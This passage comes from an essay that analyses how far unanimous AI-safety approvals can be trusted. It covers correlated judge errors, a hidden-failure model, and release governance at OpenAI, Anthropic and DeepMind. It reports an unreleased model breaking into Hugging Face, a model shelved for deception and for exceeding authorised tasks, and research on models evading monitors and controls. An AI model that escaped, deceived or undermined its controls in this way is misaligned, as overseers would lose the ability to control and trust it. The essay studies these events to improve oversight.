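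Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The researchers warn that as models' mistakes become harder to spot, people may rely more on AI oversight while the overseeing models become more likely to share those mistakes. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and does not establish what causes the similarity. Faulty questions could have contributed to the trend.

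### A panel that beat every single judge

*SynthAVE*, a July 2026 study from Amazon by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, seems to contradict Kohli. In the study, AI judges decided whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". Seven models from different developers were each given three prompts, making 21 configurations. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Yet the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

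The difference is in how much voting improved on the average judge, which was 7.2 points in the Amazon study and only 4.5 on Kohli's MNLI questions. The number of effective votes was similar in both studies, and the best judge was about four points more accurate than the average judge both in the Amazon study and on MNLI.

One reason may be that the Amazon task was easier. The average configuration was right 88% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge on MNLI. A majority vote corrects an individual's error only if most of the others are right, which happens more often when errors are rarer.

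Another reason is that the reference labels favoured the panel. The researchers generated each product description to fit a chosen label. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, which happened in 88.9% of cases, they accepted the label without human review. In those cases the panel was correct by definition and any dissenting judge was wrong. Kohli's human answers did not depend on the panel in this way.

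An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. Scarinci and colleagues' estimate from this audit implies that the panel had wrongly accepted about 2.1% of all the labels. Correcting for these errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge's true accuracy could be from 90% to 94%, depending on how often it had correctly disagreed with the panel. The panel's three-point lead could therefore be much smaller or disappear.

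The study is better evidence about which judges to combine. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but each family had only one model, so the higher figure is for the same model with different prompts. If two reviewers each pass 10% of unsafe models, both would pass 5.8% of them at a correlation of 0.53, 4.1% at 0.34, and 1% if the reviewers were independent. Three models with one prompt each were also more accurate than one model with three prompts (91.8% versus 89.9%).

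### When every judge accepts a false claim

Most of these studies score majority votes on questions with several possible answers. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) is closer to a test of approval decisions. Zhou and Lin asked three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to accept or reject factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number or name. The correlation between the models' false acceptances was 0.40 for wrong numbers and 0.37 for wrong names.

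Among the false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with wrong numbers, three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All three accepted only 3.1% of those with wrong names, but this was 18 times the expected rate. This illustrates why similar correlations remove more of the benefit of multiple approvals when errors are rarer.

The table gives the results for claims about numbers, including those the stronger model missed.

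| Approval rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no reference text | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Unanimity, no reference text | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Majority, with trusted reference text | 0% | 100% |

Requiring unanimity halved the false acceptances but also blocked nearly three quarters of the true claims. Giving the same three judges a trusted text to check against removed both kinds of error. Without references, three larger models unanimously accepted more false scientific claims than the three small ones did, 21 of 190 compared with 10.

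The perfect score is a best case, because the researchers created the false claims by changing a detail stated in the reference text. References can also distract judges from other problems. By majority vote, judges with references accepted 13.8% of false claims that contradicted themselves, compared with 1.3% for judges without references. Similarly, better evidence can correct reviewers' shared mistakes about a model release only if it reveals the hazard.

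Shared evidence can also mislead a whole panel even when every statement in it is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave AI agents feeds of truthful posts that suggested a conclusion without establishing it. In one case, an agent read a count of 13 people as the number of hostages in a siege. Panels of five agents, deciding by majority vote, accepted 59.6–75.0% of the unsupported claims, depending on the group of models. An AI judge that saw the original posts and all five agents' reports accepted 57.7–69.5%.

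The five agents were separate runs of the same model, so their votes do not measure how often models from different developers fail together. But models from more than one developer had the same weakness. Twelve of the fourteen models tested, which included GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek models, accepted more than 65% of the claims. Adding a check for whether any single post directly supported the claim improved accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Approvers reading a persuasive safety report could similarly ask which test result supports each conclusion.

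### Choosing judges for diversity

Adding more models does little by itself. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of language questions as Kohli and found that they were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Carefully choosing replacements for at most two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25–56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the models they replaced ranked in the top six, but a weaker model could add more because the strongest ones were partly redundant.

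Varying the prompt is a less reliable way to get diverse judgments. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), adding four prompt variants of the same two models raised the average correlation and slightly lowered performance. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that varying prompts and rating scales reduced bias when the judges were also different models. In that study, adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and each further judge added less.

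Judges with opposite biases can in principle cancel each other's errors. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulated a pair of weak judges, one biased towards the first answer shown and the other towards the last. The pair did better than either weak judge combined with a strong one. However, one of the weak judges did slightly better alone, so the simulation gives limited support for combining them.

Li and colleagues' method requires questions with known answers, because it selects panels partly by their accuracy. To use it, a company would need safety cases whose correct verdicts it already knew. A panel chosen for diversity on those cases might not be diverse on a new hazard.

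### From classification to safety

It is uncertain how far these correlations apply to judging whether a model is safe. Kohli warns that the correlations may differ for open-ended assessments and code review. A safety reviewer might have to read long records of a model's behaviour, notice that a test was missing and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two models that make the same mistakes about short sentences might notice different problems in those records. They might also share an assumption about what a dangerous model looks like, which none of these question sets would reveal.

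Kohli's judges were also wrong on about a third of the MNLI questions. A useful safety reviewer would have to miss far fewer hazards, so the correlation between reviewers' errors could be different. The models Kohli tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

The studies show that independent errors are a poor default assumption. Errors overlapped substantially when models compared sentences, chose between responses, checked product descriptions and assessed factual claims. But a correlation measured on one kind of case may not hold for another. Zhou and Lin's three judges showed little sign of shared errors on claims that contradicted themselves, so their test did not flag the panel as risky. When they replaced those claims with ones containing wrong numbers, the same panel accepted 42.9% of the false claims.

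## How strong is the evidence when every approver says yes?

Three approvals out of three are usually good evidence that a model is safe. But the evidence is much weaker than it seems if the review might have approved any model, safe or not. In the example below, a 5% chance of such a failure makes the evidence fifty times weaker, and a fourth approval weakens it slightly further.

An error rate is the chance of a particular vote given whether the model is safe. But a board member or regulator who reads a review knows the vote and has to judge whether the model is safe. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the vote is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means the vote is no help, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that the model is safe. Multiplying the odds of safety before the vote by this ratio gives the odds after it.

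Suppose an approver says yes to 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A yes is then 9 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, a likelihood ratio of 9. If an observer initially thought the model was 80% likely to be safe (odds of 4 to 1), one yes should raise that to 97.3% (36 to 1). If the approvers' errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so three approvals have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and raise the probability from 80% to 99.97%. These figures are illustrative, as are any below without a source.

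### A review that approves everything

Now suppose that the whole process sometimes fails and approves whatever it is shown. The tests might be unable to detect any hazard, or the approvers might believe that management has already decided. Let *r* be the probability of such a hidden failure. Otherwise the approvers vote independently, with false-approval rate *p* and false-refusal rate *q*. The likelihood ratio of *n* approvals out of *n* is then

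[r + (1 − r)(1 − q)ⁿ] / [r + (1 − r)pⁿ].

The top line is the chance that a safe model gets every approval, and the bottom line is the chance that an unsafe model does. The table uses *p* = *q* = 0.10.

| Approvals, with no refusals | r = 0 | r = 1% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 40.8 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 66.6 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 65.3 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59.4 | 12.2 |
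| 10 | 3.5 billion | 35.5 | 7.6 |

If *r* is 5%, three approvals raise the probability that the model is safe from 80% to 98.3%. An observer who assumed independence would calculate 99.97%. The remaining 1.7% chance that the model is unsafe is about fifty times what that observer would calculate.

The ratio peaks at three approvals because, in a working review, three approvers almost never all say yes to an unsafe model. When an unsafe model does get three approvals, the review has failed 98% of the time, and in a failed review a fourth approver would say yes too. Larger working panels also agree less often to approve safe models, because each approver wrongly refuses one in ten. Three approvers all say yes to 73% of safe models, but ten all say yes to only 35%. So when ten people who each make mistakes all say yes, it is a sign that something other than their judgment produced the agreement.

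If working approvers never refused a safe model, the ratio would rise towards 1/*r*, which is 20 when *r* is 5%, and level off instead of falling. No panel can exceed this limit, whatever its error rates. An observer who starts out 80% confident that a model is safe and wants to reach 99.9% needs a ratio of about 250, which no number of approvals can provide unless *r* is below 0.4%.

A split vote can be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. In this model a failed review never produces a refusal, so a single refusal proves that the review was working. Two approvals and one refusal have a ratio of 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9, whatever the value of *r*. Three approvals are stronger evidence only when *r* is below about 8.3%. With four approvers, a unanimous vote is stronger than one with a single refusal only when *r* is below 0.8%, and with five, only when it is below 0.08%.

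With three approvers, the reversal makes little practical difference. If *r* is 10%, a unanimous vote raises an 80% probability to 96.8% and a split vote raises it to 97.3%. With five approvers and an *r* of 5%, a unanimous vote raises it to 98.0% and a split vote to 99.97%.

A failure rate of 5% would be hard to notice from individual records, because it raises each approver's false-approval rate only from 10% to 14.5%. But it produces an error correlation of 0.31 on unsafe models, which is no higher than many of the correlations that researchers have found between AI judges. (Those correlations need not come from reviews that approve everything.)

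### Witnesses and prime numbers

Police line-ups can fail in the same way. If the suspect is the only person in the line who fits the description, witness after witness may pick that person, guilty or not. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how much confidence to place in unanimous witnesses given this risk.

Gunn and colleagues took the witnesses' error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime. Witnesses failed to pick the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% still picked somebody, so witnesses would pick an innocent suspect from a line-up of six about 13.3% of the time. Gunn and colleagues assumed that a biased line-up makes each witness pick the suspect 90% of the time, and that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone testifies.

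If 1% of line-ups are biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Putting the paper's figures into the formula gives about 94% for three witnesses and 59% for ten. If no line-up were biased, three witnesses would be enough for 98%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

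The 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and Gunn and colleagues suspect that real line-ups go wrong more than 1% of the time. They also assume that a line-up is either fair for every witness or heavily biased for every witness. In practice the police might run it properly for some witnesses and badly for others, and agreement among the first group would still be worth something even if the second group agreed too.

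In an example from cryptography by Gunn and colleagues, confidence levels off as passes accumulate but doesn't fall. Encryption software often needs large prime numbers, and it checks each candidate with a test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of a wrong pass to one in 2¹²⁸. But a stray error in the computer's memory can make the program pass everything. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. After about 21 rounds, further testing hardly helps. It doesn't reduce confidence either, because a true prime passes every round, so a working test would also produce a perfect score.

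### The court that acquitted when every judge convicted

In the Babylonian Talmud (available on Sefaria with an English translation), Rav Kahana states that if every judge of a Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, votes to convict in a capital case, the court acquits the defendant. Ordinary capital courts had 23 judges and needed a majority of at least two to convict.

The Talmud gives a procedural reason for the rule. The court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thought of a reason to acquit, but if all the judges already favoured conviction, none of them would be looking for one. *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes how later scholars disagreed about the rule. In the nineteenth century, Zvi Hirsch Chajes thought unanimity was a reason to suspect collusion. The medieval scholar Meir Abulafia read the word for "acquit" as "send away"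 and concluded that the court should execute the defendant at once, because unanimity made guilt certain.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* turns Chajes's suspicion into a mathematical model, which is the hidden-failure model with conviction in place of approval. With some probability, a ruler or prosecutor has captured the court, and the judges convict unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise the judges vote independently, and each is right more than half the time. Dewan proves that above a certain probability of capture, a unanimous conviction is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction with one dissent.

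For a court of 23, the threshold is about one in a billion even if each judge is right only 60% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because it assumes that a captured court never produces a dissent. If it occasionally does, one dissent no longer proves that the court was free.

In Gunn and colleagues' model of the Sanhedrin, a conviction is stronger evidence of guilt when a few judges dissent than when none do. In a biased trial, each judge votes to convict with probability 95%, so most biased trials have at least one dissent. In a fair trial, judges convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, rates borrowed from a study of juries. If half of all defendants are guilty and 1% of trials are biased, guilt is 59% likely after a unanimous conviction, 79% after a vote of 22 to 1, and 99.9% after a vote of 19 to 4. Gunn and colleagues caution that the exact numbers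 are unlikely to be right, partly because the judges talked to one another.

A similar argument applies to scientists. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén considers a layperson who knows only how many of 100 experts accept a theory, and who sees a 1% chance that nearly all the experts outside the majority simply followed it. Without such groupthink, each of those experts would accept a true theory 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. On these assumptions, the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 is only about as strong as acceptance by 86.

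Dellsén also identifies when some dissent is better evidence for a theory than none. If independent experts would almost never agree on a false theory, this happens when the ratio of near-agreement to full agreement is higher among independent experts assessing a true theory than among experts engaged in groupthink. The argument does not apply to questions on which experts are hardly ever wrong, so unanimity among geographers is no reason to be less sure that the Earth is round.

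### When the failed process still responds to the truth

In the hidden-failure model, the verdict of a failed review does not depend on the model under review. Many failures are less complete. Suppose two approvers copy the third in 5% of cases, and the third judges the model competently, as in the common-cause mixture. Three approvals then have a ratio of 124, compared with 14.6 if the failed review approves everything. However common copying becomes, the ratio for three approvals never falls below 9, the value of one competent judgment, and three approvals are always stronger evidence than two approvals and one refusal.

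The reversal can still occur on larger panels. With five approvers and the same 5% rate of copying, unanimity has a ratio of 121, while four approvals and one refusal have a ratio of 729. But unanimity remains strong evidence for the model, so the observer loses much less by taking it at face value.

Dewan makes the same distinction between capture and a *cascade*, in which judges follow earlier votes. The first votes in a cascade reflect evidence, so even a unanimous result still depends on the truth. Cascades occur among real experts. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) compared sequential and simultaneous votes on committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. They estimate that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of sequential votes were cast against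 the voter's own assessment for this reason. An observer should therefore discount a unanimous sequential vote, but less heavily than a vote that was decided in advance.

A failed review may still distinguish slightly between safe and unsafe models. Suppose that, when the review fails, each approver independently says yes to 98% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones. With a 5% failure rate, the ratio still peaks at three approvals, at 16.9. It falls until there are about forty approvals and then rises again, because even a small difference in approval rates adds up over many votes. The ratio doesn't exceed its value at three until there are more than ninety approvals, so the later rise doesn't help a company with only a handful of approvers.

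Failures might also be more common for unsafe models, for instance if a company is most reluctant to hear objections when it knows that a product has problems. If the review fails for 10% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, the ratio for three approvals drops from 14.6 to 7.4. Gunn and colleagues make a similar point about contaminated evidence, that if contamination is more common on one side, signs of it are themselves a clue.

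### Why manufactured dissent does not help

Requiring someone to vote no in every review would remove the difference that makes a refusal informative, because the observer could no longer tell a real objection from a staged one. Suppose even failed reviews include the one refusal the company expects. With *r* at 5%, two approvals and one refusal would then have a ratio of 3.7 instead of 9.

Refusing to release a model because the vote was unanimous would give approvers a reason to vote dishonestly. Glatt describes the dilemma of a Sanhedrin judge who thinks the defendant innocent after 22 colleagues have voted to convict. An honest vote leads to execution, while a vote to convict makes the court unanimous and saves the defendant. The eighteenth-century commentator Chaim ibn Attar held that the judge must vote honestly anyway. Similarly, an approver who wanted a release might vote no just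 to avoid unanimity. Once people vote strategically, formulas based on their honest error rates no longer apply.

Experiments on group decisions also favour real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members truly disagreed at the start avoided a one-sided search for information better than groups that used a *devil's advocate*, a member assigned to argue against the favoured option. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) cites an earlier experiment in which a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to find more support for what they already thought. A company can still assign someone to look for flaws. Their findings may be valuable, but an observer learns nothing from the mere fact that they objected.

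### What a recorded refusal can prove

A sincere refusal proves that at least one approver could say no in that review, but not that the others judged independently. With three approvers, two may have copied each other while the third dissented, or all three may have relied on the same flawed test. For example, an approver's objection to how a model handles personal data doesn't show that anyone looked critically at the biological-weapons tests.

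A refusal is also evidence against the model. If the review is certainly working, two approvals give a ratio of 81, and a refusal from a third approver lowers it to 9. But the refusal suggests that the review is working, and which effect is larger depends on how likely the observer thought it was that the review had failed.

Approvers' reasons can matter more than the number of approvals. If the dissenter describes a dangerous result that the others overlooked, an observer should check that result rather than estimate how much weight a typical refusal deserves. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that when scientists disagree, reporting only the majority's view can hide the justifications and lines of evidence behind it. Reasons are also useful when nobody dissents. Kohli found that unanimous answers from AI panels are less reliable than they would be if the panel members judged independently.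 For such panels, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes searching for evidence against the agreed answer and checking whether the panel still agrees.

A record of past votes can help an observer estimate *r*. If three independent approvers each refuse one safe model in ten, they would all approve ten safe models in a row only 4% of the time. A panel with that record therefore either makes fewer false refusals than expected or is not really judging. If each approver refuses only one safe model in a hundred, the same record would occur 74% of the time and would be no cause for suspicion.

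Under a unanimity rule, every released model has a yes from every approver, because a single refusal would have stopped it. Outsiders who see only these approvals cannot distinguish a careful panel from one that approves everything. To tell them apart, they would also need to see which models and earlier versions the panel refused, and why.

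## Who approves a frontier model release, and what do they share?

At OpenAI, only one person has to approve a new model before its release. A committee advises that person and the board can reverse the decision, but neither has to approve the release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also decide internally. Outside organisations test some models and publish findings, but they do not vote on releases.

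Unlike each of the three signatories in the earlier examples, an adviser cannot stop a release. Good advice can still prevent false approvals by lowering the decision-maker's error rate *p*, but it does not add a second approval.

### OpenAI's single approval

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can reject the recommendation or decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

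The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". This is weaker than a required approval, since a release goes ahead even if the committee never reviews it, whereas a missing required approval would block it. The board can correct mistakes only in the decisions it examines, perhaps after the model is already in use.

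The chief executive or designate also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A recommendation from several people may therefore reflect the judgment of only the chair, whom the decision-maker appointed.

This procedure may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for its newer systems. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had also found signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical, the framework's highest risk level for cyberattacks.

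In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, the company's first at that level. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company therefore had to decide what "adequate" meant when a particular model's further development depended on the decision. If the same people write a standard and apply it, a mistake in the standard affects all their judgments, and commercial pressure to release the model can influence both steps.

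### When one missed result cancels later checks

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. For a model that reaches a danger threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations. But if the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may conclude the model is not dangerous and recommend no further action.

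If outside testers examine a model only after a worrying internal result, they cannot catch a hazard that the internal tests missed, even if they have different skills and methods. To make such misses less likely, OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and it treats each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, it has also treated models as dangerous when it could not rule the danger out.

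For some risks, approvers may have little test evidence. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework does include harmful manipulation, but OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing before release.

A wrong estimate can also remove a safeguard that might have exposed the error, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing.

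### The dispute over the preparedness team

It is also unclear who now produces some of the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The two accounts have different implications for the quality of the evidence. If the team has gone, the people who assess catastrophic risks may now work for managers who are also responsible for releasing models. If it remains, a dedicated group may still be doing that work. The framework does not settle the question, because it assigns duties to the advisory group, the chief executive and the board committee but does not guarantee a separate team of testers. Under either account, the testers and the decision-maker work for the same company.

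### GPT-6.1 Astra: a review that said no

OpenAI's internal review has stopped at least one major release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

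This is good evidence that the review does not approve every model. It also shows that a company can refuse a flagship model based on its own tests. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI did not sign their agreements until seven weeks later.

Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's leaders act on bad results, which is evidence of a low *b* in the earlier model of a shared report. It is weak evidence about *m*, the chance that a report fails to show a hazard, because the tests did find the problem in this case.

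OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in *AI #195*. An observer would want to know how the developer corrected the earlier problems. If it trains a model against the tests that the previous one failed, passing them is weaker evidence than passing new tests.

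### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. They did not need approval from either body.

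Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) describes new reports and outside reviewers but does not mention who signs off on a release. If the two officials still decide together, Anthropic has two approvers, who both rely on evidence from the company's staff.

Anthropic's new *Risk Reports* appear every three to six months. They describe what its models can do, how people could misuse them, how the models themselves could cause harm, and how well the safeguards work. In some circumstances, Anthropic must appoint outside experts to review a report and publish their assessment. These reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest, and they see the report with few or no redactions. As of February, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, but the company was running pilots.

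Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy strengthened the trust's role in April, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick only sympathetic ones. The trust can also request an outside review and receives regular briefings. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating reports between their regular dates.

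A reviewer who reads a Risk Report can find bad reasoning, an unsupported conclusion or a missing test. But Anthropic promises reviewers access to the report, not the chance to repeat the tests, so a falsely reassuring test result could mislead them too. The reports also follow a schedule, so a review may come well after a release.

In 2024 Anthropic publicly admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A flaw of this kind could mislead everyone who relies on the evaluations. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's ability was low, and it disclosed the omission in its internal report.

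Even a complete report may not settle how risky a model is. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

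### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, for models that reach certain dangerous capability levels. Under the February 2025 version, Google could make such a model generally available only after an internal governance body found the safety case adequate. The framework names several councils that can approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A September 2025 revision extended the reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

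On paper, this is closer to a committee decision than OpenAI's procedure is. But the framework does not specify how the members vote or how many must agree, so an outsider cannot derive a *k*-of-*n* rule from it. The councils also belong to the company that builds the model and writes the safety case.

Google consults outsiders, but those it consulted on Gemini 3 had no vote on its release. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025) reports that Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other firms.

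### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to study risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. OpenAI treated the results as a supplement to its own evaluations.

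Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders need to get involved earlier. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

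On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their work focuses on training and internal use, so it is not a release review.

Apollo Research has the largest team with a published size. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They will examine training, safety tests and real use inside OpenAI, and ask whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let Apollo see selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and run its own tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to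 remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

METR, another testing organisation, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This could give direct evidence about *m*, which a second reading of OpenAI's report could not.

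Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can read selected tests, many transcripts and the models' raw reasoning, and can use some of their own tests. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce. The staff members need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request.

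Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models available only inside the company. The public will therefore not see its findings on at least one of the models it examines. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version. This may be the pilot's most useful feature for release decisions, because the committee will have evidence that OpenAI's executives did not write or edit, and it can pass on concerns to a board that has the power to reverse those decisions.

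OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it expects broader access in early 2027. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. OpenAI says the programme meets the company's commitments under an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz considers it a step back from the pledge but praises the choice of partners.

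OpenAI also influences what assessors look for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments in September. One principle gives it time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible for security flaws. But if every assessor works from the developer's list of topics, they could all miss a hazard that isn't on it.

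### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models with their own staff. Neither approves releases, but their evidence is more independent than a second opinion on a developer's report, because they can find hazards that the developer's tests did not show.

OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the centre had found them after the product's release, too late to influence the original decision to release it.

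The UK institute's report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, is directly relevant to one of OpenAI's own judgments. The institute built a simulated company network, hardened it against attack and left no deliberate way in. Both models broke in without help in every completed run and did original security research to do so, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

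The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI and the institute could still both be wrong, but they would probably need to make different mistakes, because a flaw in OpenAI's tests would not by itself make a model succeed on the institute's network.

A setup error in the institute's test gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. Both conditions made the task easier, so the result does not show how the models would do against an alert security team. An approver who relied on this test alone might overestimate the danger, but OpenAI's separate evaluations make it less likely that the setup error explains the whole result.

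The agreement covers only part of the release decision. OpenAI rates what a model can do, then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The institute switched the safeguards off, so its results support the rating but do not show whether the safeguards are adequate. Its report also appeared after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

By breaking in, the models proved that they could do so under the test conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure could mean either that it lacked the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. Outside tests are therefore more convincing when they confirm a danger than when they find none.

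### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December must also form internal safety teams by then, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The underlying accord, which the companies signed in September, is voluntary.

The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for standards, so companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An audit of internal controls could establish that a company ran every required test and that the right official signed the form, but the model could still be unsafe if the tests were inadequate. To catch such a model, an auditor would need to examine the tests themselves or run others.

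An auditor would become an approver only if the company agreed not to release a model without the auditor's approval. Otherwise, a critical audit might still persuade the chief executive or the board, as other outside advice might.

### What the participants have in common

The table compares the participants' evidence, methods and staff. "Through staff" means that an official can have the company's employees run more tests.

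| Participant | Say over release | Test results read | Who produced them | Own tests? | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
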